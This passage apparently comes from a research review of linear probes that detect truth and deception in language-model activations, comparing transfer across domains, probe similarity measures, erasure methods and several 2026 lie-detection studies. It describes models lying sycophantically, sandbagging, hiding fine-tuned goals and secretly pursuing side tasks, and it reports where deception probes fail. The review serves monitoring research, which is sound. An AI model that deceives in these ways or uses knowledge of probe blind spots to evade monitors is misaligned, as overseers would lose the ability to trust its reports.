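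There is some direct evidence that supplied errors differ from a model's own. CH-Wang and colleagues compared probes trained on artificial hallucinations with probes trained on natural ones from the same task. For news summaries, the artificial ones came from BUMP, a dataset of reference summaries to which other researchers had added errors by hand. For the other two tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues created them by changing the source so that it no longer supported the reference response.

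| Task | Trained on artificial, tested on natural | Trained and tested on natural | Trained on natural, tested on artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Conversation | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

For restaurants, a probe trained on artificial errors did no better than random guessing on natural ones, even though the task was the same. Probes trained on natural errors did well on artificial ones for both conversation and restaurants. A good result on supplied answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well a probe would detect a model's own mistakes. However, this experiment did not test mixtures, and *The Confidence Manifold* leaves freely generated answers to future work.

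Supplied answers don't guarantee a shared direction either, since the nearly perpendicular directions in *Correctness Is a Direction* came from them. Using a direction from ARC science questions to choose answers in related exam subjects was 6 to 20 points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities, but the same direction failed on TruthfulQA. So the similarity of the datasets matters no matter who writes the answers. The unseen datasets in the average from *The Confidence Manifold* were all closer to its training data than mathematics is to trivia.

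The choice of model could also contribute. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested correctness probes across three datasets without retraining them. A Llama model's probes kept 81% of their average lead over always guessing the more common label, while probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that baseline. *No Answer Needed* found that Llama 3.3 70B transferred across more pairs of datasets than the smaller models it tested. Azizian and colleagues got similar results from all three of their models, but none had more than about 8 billion parameters.

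One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could build two versions of the seven datasets used by Azizian and colleagues, one with the model's own answers and one with supplied right and wrong answers. After balancing and centering every dataset, they could train probes on six datasets and test them on the seventh, holding out each dataset in turn. If probes transferred only in the supplied version, the source of the answers would be the main cause. If probes failed on mathematics and biology in both versions, the positive results would probably be due more to the similarity between their training and test sets.

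## Does success on every domain in the mix show a universal truth direction?

A probe can work on every domain in its training mixture without having found a universal truth direction, because the sum of several unrelated directions can work just as well. In Azizian and colleagues' earlier experiment, separately trained probes added together did about as well as one trained jointly, which hinted at this possibility. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, makes a stronger case for shared directions because it covers more kinds of truth, adds several kinds of lying, and analyzes the directions themselves.

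They hypothesize that a model contains some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in a few and some that work in only one, and that a probe trained on a single domain learns a blend of them. If so, even successful transfer doesn't rule out narrow directions.

### Five kinds of truth and several kinds of lying

The main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ten domains.

| Domain | Example or setting |
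|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" |
| Logical | "99 < 100" |
| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly" |
| Ethical | The model says whether a described action is wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | The model abandons its own answer to agree with a user |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The prompt asks for a dishonest speaker, so a true statement counts as the lie |
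| Insider trading, sandbagging and role-play (three earlier benchmarks) | The model deceives, or underperforms on purpose, to reach a goal |

For the sycophancy data, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, first on their own and then with a note from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same expert favored the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

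The probes are logistic regressions on the average activation over the answer's tokens at layer 33.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional claims | Empirical claims | 0.99 |
| One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
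| All domains | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes trained on any of the five truth types also transferred well to the other four. Part of this success could come from how Gemini-3-Pro made the false claims for the first four types. It wrote true claims and then made them false by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. The word "not" should therefore appear mostly in false claims in all four types, so mixing those types wouldn't cancel the link. The ethical data doesn't share this link, because "This is not wrong" is the right answer for every acceptable action. Since probes transferred to and from the ethical data too, negation can't be the whole explanation.

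### How perpendicular directions can pass the test

Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe with five-fold cross-validation. They split the examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The probe had therefore trained on other examples from every test domain, so this was only an in-domain test.

Like the earlier patchwork of attention heads, a sum of perpendicular directions can pass such a test. Suppose three tasks have nothing in common. In the first, true items are at $(1,0,0,0)$ and false ones at $(-1,0,0,0)$. The second and third tasks use only the second and third coordinates, respectively, in the same way. The three truth directions are perpendicular, and their sum is $(1,1,1,0)$. Along this direction, every true item in all three tasks scores 1 and every false item scores −1. On a fourth task that uses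 only the fourth coordinate, every item scores 0, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Combining directions usually worsens performance on a given task, because the sum includes noise from the directions that the task doesn't use. The next table shows the AUROC of a sum of perpendicular directions for two distances between the average true item and the average false one, measured in standard deviations. It assumes that items vary equally in every direction.

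| Distance | Probe for one task | Sum for 3 tasks | Sum for 10 tasks | Any sum, on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The joint probe of Ying and colleagues lost little or nothing on its ten domains. This would be evidence against a pure sum of perpendicular directions if the distance were 4, but not if it were 10. An in-domain score close to 1 is compatible with either distance, so the joint probe's success doesn't settle whether the probe is such a sum.

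Training on nine domains and testing on the tenth would be more informative. In the paper's closest experiment to this, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims scored only 0.62 on sycophantic lying in the same model.

### A direction for truth, or for doing what was asked?

The joint probe cannot simply be measuring whether a statement is true, because a true statement should score high in the empirical data but low in the expectation-inverted data, where it is the lie. A direction that represents "the answer is what the user asked for" could handle both cases, since the user asks for a fact in one and a dishonest speaker in the other. The score of 0.28 in the other direction is consistent with this, because a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying probably learned something close to literal truth with the sign reversed.

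Von Klinski and colleagues use almost the opposite labels. Part of their training data includes an instruction to always give the wrong answer, and they label the correct answer as true even though it disobeys the instruction. No single direction can fit both papers' labels in such cases. Detecting honesty towards the user in general is a different goal from detecting false statements in general, and a mixture that includes both papers' data would train the probe on contradictory labels.

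### Do separately trained probes agree?

Ying and colleagues then asked why some probes transfer and others don't. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all 8,192 numbers in an activation as equally important, but their data varies mostly along fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in weights that hardly affect any score. To correct for this, the researchers used Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

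$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probe directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data's activations.

For example, take two probes with weights $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Their ordinary cosine similarity is $(1-9)/10=-0.8$, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose that the first coordinate has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second a variance of only 0.01. The Mahalanobis similarity is

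$$\frac{1-9\cdot 0.01}{1+9\cdot 0.01}=\frac{0.91}{1.09}\approx 0.83$$

The probes mostly agree, because the coordinate on which they disagree barely varies.

Across pairs of domains, Mahalanobis similarity predicted transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Definitional and empirical probes, for instance, transfer almost perfectly even though their cosine similarity is near zero. Low cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that two domains have separate truth signals, which weakens one of Azizian and colleagues' arguments and the similar one in *Correctness Is a Direction*. It doesn't affect the evidence from probes that failed to transfer.

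The $R^2$ of 0.98 is less impressive than it seems. The formula's numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. If one of the probes was trained on the test domain and ranks its items almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will rank them well too. Training that probe also requires labelled data from the test domain, so users can't rely on the measure to predict that a detector will fail on an unfamiliar kind of lie. A high value also doesn't show whether the scores correlate because both probes track truth or because both track the same nuisance feature.

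### Removing one direction at a time

To isolate general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues extended iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for removing information from activations. Their version, Stratified INLP, works as follows.

1. Train a probe on all domains together and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, leaving only the part perpendicular to it. Train a new joint probe on what remains, and repeat until there are several general directions.
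3. Do the same for groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional claims.
4. With all those directions removed, train probes on each domain separately, again removing each direction before looking for the next.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four also did well in every domain. Directions from the last step had high accuracy in their own domain but scored close to 0.5 in the others. The paper gives inconsistent figures, from 4 to about 22, for how many directions the researchers removed before that step.

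Finding five general directions does rule out the simplest patchwork. In the example with three perpendicular tasks, a second direction that works on all three would need a positive weight on each of the first three coordinates. No such direction is perpendicular to $(1,1,1,0)$, so the second joint probe would fail on at least one task. The real domains must therefore each have more than one usable direction.

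That still leaves two possibilities. If every domain had five private directions, each of five successive joint probes could combine a different one from each domain. Or a single shared signal could produce several directions, because the direction logistic regression finds can differ from the truth axis, as in the earlier two-number example. If truth lies along $(1,0)$ and the probe along $(1,-1)$, removing the probe's direction leaves $(0.5,0.5)$, part of the signal that the next probe can find. So the number of directions need not equal the number of separate truth signals.

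The domain-specific directions have a similar problem. They may not be kinds of truth, as Ying and colleagues treat them, because a direction that tracks a quirk in how one dataset's false claims were written would also survive the earlier steps, work on that dataset and fail on all the others.

### Erasing one kind of truth

A second method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the smallest change to activations that prevents any linear probe from recovering a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased the truth label of one type at a time, retrained probes on the altered activations, and repeated the transfer tests.

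Probes for the erased type fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly in their own domains, so those domains did not depend on what had been erased. But transfer between the remaining types now failed completely for some pairs, while still working well for others.

The erasure result is better evidence about sharing than the joint probe's score. If one direction were responsible for all the transfer, erasing it would stop transfer everywhere. If each pair of types shared its own direction, erasing a third type would not affect transfer between them. The mixed result suggests that some directions are shared by several types but not all. For instance, if the only direction that definitional and empirical claims share is also shared by fictional claims, erasing fictional truth will stop transfer between the first two, but truth will still be detectable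 within each.

The researchers also fitted a model in which every possible group of domains can have its own shared subspace. The fit gave the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, a result they describe as "structurally patchwork". The model is only approximate, because it treats performance above chance as a sum of positive contributions and so can't represent an inverted probe, such as the one that scored 0.28. Still, their best description of the data is a set of overlapping directions, none of which accounts for most of the probes' performance.

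### Does the model use the general direction?

Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding each direction, multiplied by −2, to the model's activations at layer 15. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the gap in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions increased this gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These are small effects, changing the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% and 7%.

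They suggest that the test favored the domain-specific directions because most of these came from factual data, whereas the general direction also mixes in sycophancy. Consistent with this, the sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. They also suggest that general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones, and that the model uses only the components. A general direction could then be useful for monitoring but not for steering, much like $(1,1,1,0)$ in the example above. Repeating the experiment on questions where the model tends to flatter the user would help distinguish these explanations.

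### Sycophancy before and after post-training

How broadly a truth direction applies also depends on the model's training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims, and the table gives the probes' AUROC on sycophantic lying.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

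Post-training seems to have made chat models represent sycophantic lying less like ordinary falsehood, and the researchers suggest that this could help explain why these models flatter users more. The evidence is only correlational, and in two Qwen models the change appeared only with much stronger regularization. Laubrock found the opposite trend for negation, so there is probably no general rule about whether further training makes truth directions more universal.

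### Testing on unfamiliar kinds of lying

Several studies from 2026 come closer to the missing test by training probes on some kinds of deception and testing them on others, and their results vary widely.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, combined the training data of an earlier lie-detection benchmark with examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest assistant responses. They tested probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four other kinds of lying. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression at two depths in the model. The last column shows probes trained on the test dataset itself, using activations from a follow-up question about deception.

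| Kind of lying | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same kind, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The scores of 0.14 and 0.13 show that the probe picked up a signal but ranked most lies and honest answers the wrong way round. This may be because refusing to help with something hazardous normally counts as good behavior, so a probe may treat the denial as honest. Whatever the cause, two sources of training data were too few. A probe modelled on Bürger and colleagues' truth and polarity directions did no better overall, with an average AUROC of 0.48.

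*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues against a universal deception detector. Its probes learned to distinguish honest from dishonest instructions attached to the same facts, and the wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe raised the average AUROC on ten deception datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set targeting particular kinds of deception raised it to 0.797.

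The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the test results. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time. More importantly for training on varied data, each probe learned from only one pair of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe trained on many pairs would do.

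Lies that a model learned through fine-tuning may be harder to detect than lies it tells because of a prompt. *Did you lie?* fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behavior or belief, such as an assumption that the user is female, and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they had it. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the fine-tuned models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the drop in accuracy came from a badly placed threshold. The researchers retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, so the drop wasn't simply due to using a direction found before fine-tuning that no longer worked.

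*Telling FIBS* reports the most encouraging results. Its 28 families of training data consist mostly of statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, but it tests four kinds of probe on quite different behavior.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| An agent secretly pursues a side task (SHADE-Arena) | Best AUROC of 0.987 |
| Models developed in China give false answers on political questions | AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model |
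| Fine-tuned models deny a hidden goal | AUROC from 0.90 to 0.997 on five of eight models, and 0.63 to 0.83 on the other three |

The strongest probes combined many tokens and layers, but on larger models, single-token probes averaged over several layers were usually almost as good. One exception was Kimi K3, where the linear version scored 0.89 on the secret side tasks and the more complex probes scored 0.98. A single hyperplane might therefore cover most, but not all, of these cases.

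Detection of the side tasks kept improving with more training data, up to about 153,000 examples. Every training set drew equally from all 28 families, so these gains came from more examples, not more kinds of lying. In the forty-dataset experiment, by contrast, ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues' linear probes had far fewer weights to fit than the larger probes here, which could explain some of the difference.

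The unfamiliar lies may have resembled the training data because they shared its format. About three quarters of the training examples end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers often asked a similar question at test time, with the answer already filled in. In those tests, sabotage, political falsehoods and hidden goals all become a false "yes" or "no" about the model's own conduct. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but it means the probe no longer has to recognize each kind of lie directly. For the hidden goals, the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

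### Is the general direction missing or just hard to find?

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) suggests that a usable direction can exist even when ordinary training misses it. Yoo and Skapars trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play deception alone and broke the model's activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then chose a few of the top 100 components by checking which improved performance on the target dataset. The probes' weights still came only from the role-play data.

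| Target | All activations | Chosen components | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

An average of 14 or 15 components was enough. But the researchers chose a different set for each target, using labelled examples from that target. The result therefore shows that each target shares something with role-play deception, not that they all share the same thing. Only five components appeared in more than one target's set.

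When a language model instead chose the components from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without target data, the AUROC was 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging. Training on varied data is another way to choose components. It should favor those that work in many settings, provided the mixture includes the settings where the others fail.

Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, without assuming that it covers every kind of deception. The stress tests of von Klinski and colleagues support this caution. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe trained on follow-up questions about lying scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading correlations. But it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same false-believing persona, presumably because of another correlation that nobody had tested for.

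### Four meanings of "universal"

Some of the disagreement about universal truth directions comes from using the word for four different properties.

| Universal across | What the direction must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Polarities | Separate true from false in both affirmative and negated statements | It ranks "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Italy" |
| Tasks | Work on a task that was absent from training | It works on trivia but not on mathematics |
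| Kinds of lying | Work on lies with new motives or in new settings | It detects lies told under instruction but misses flattery |
| Models | Correspond to a direction in other models | A probe moved to another model gives unrelated scores |

Bürger and colleagues base the title *Truth is Universal* mainly on the first property and on finding the same two-dimensional structure in several model families. Liu and colleagues use "universal" to mean the second property. Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, the truth-and-polarity probe had an average AUROC of 0.48 on new kinds of lying.

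Testing a probe on lies about a new subject also doesn't test it on a new kind of lie. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about any one of three subjects had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about each of the other two. But the lies shared a prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

Universality across models needs a looser definition, because the same position in two models' activation vectors has no shared meaning, and the vectors may differ in length. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) tested probes transferred between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from separate pretraining runs. The transferred probes' truth scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with those of the receiving model's own probes. Rotating one model's probe weights to match the other's improved the agreement, but not to the level found between models with a common ancestor.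 Some improvement was expected because the researchers fitted the rotation to both models' probes. At most, unrelated models share a similar arrangement of truth directions, and a user would still have to train or align a probe for each model.
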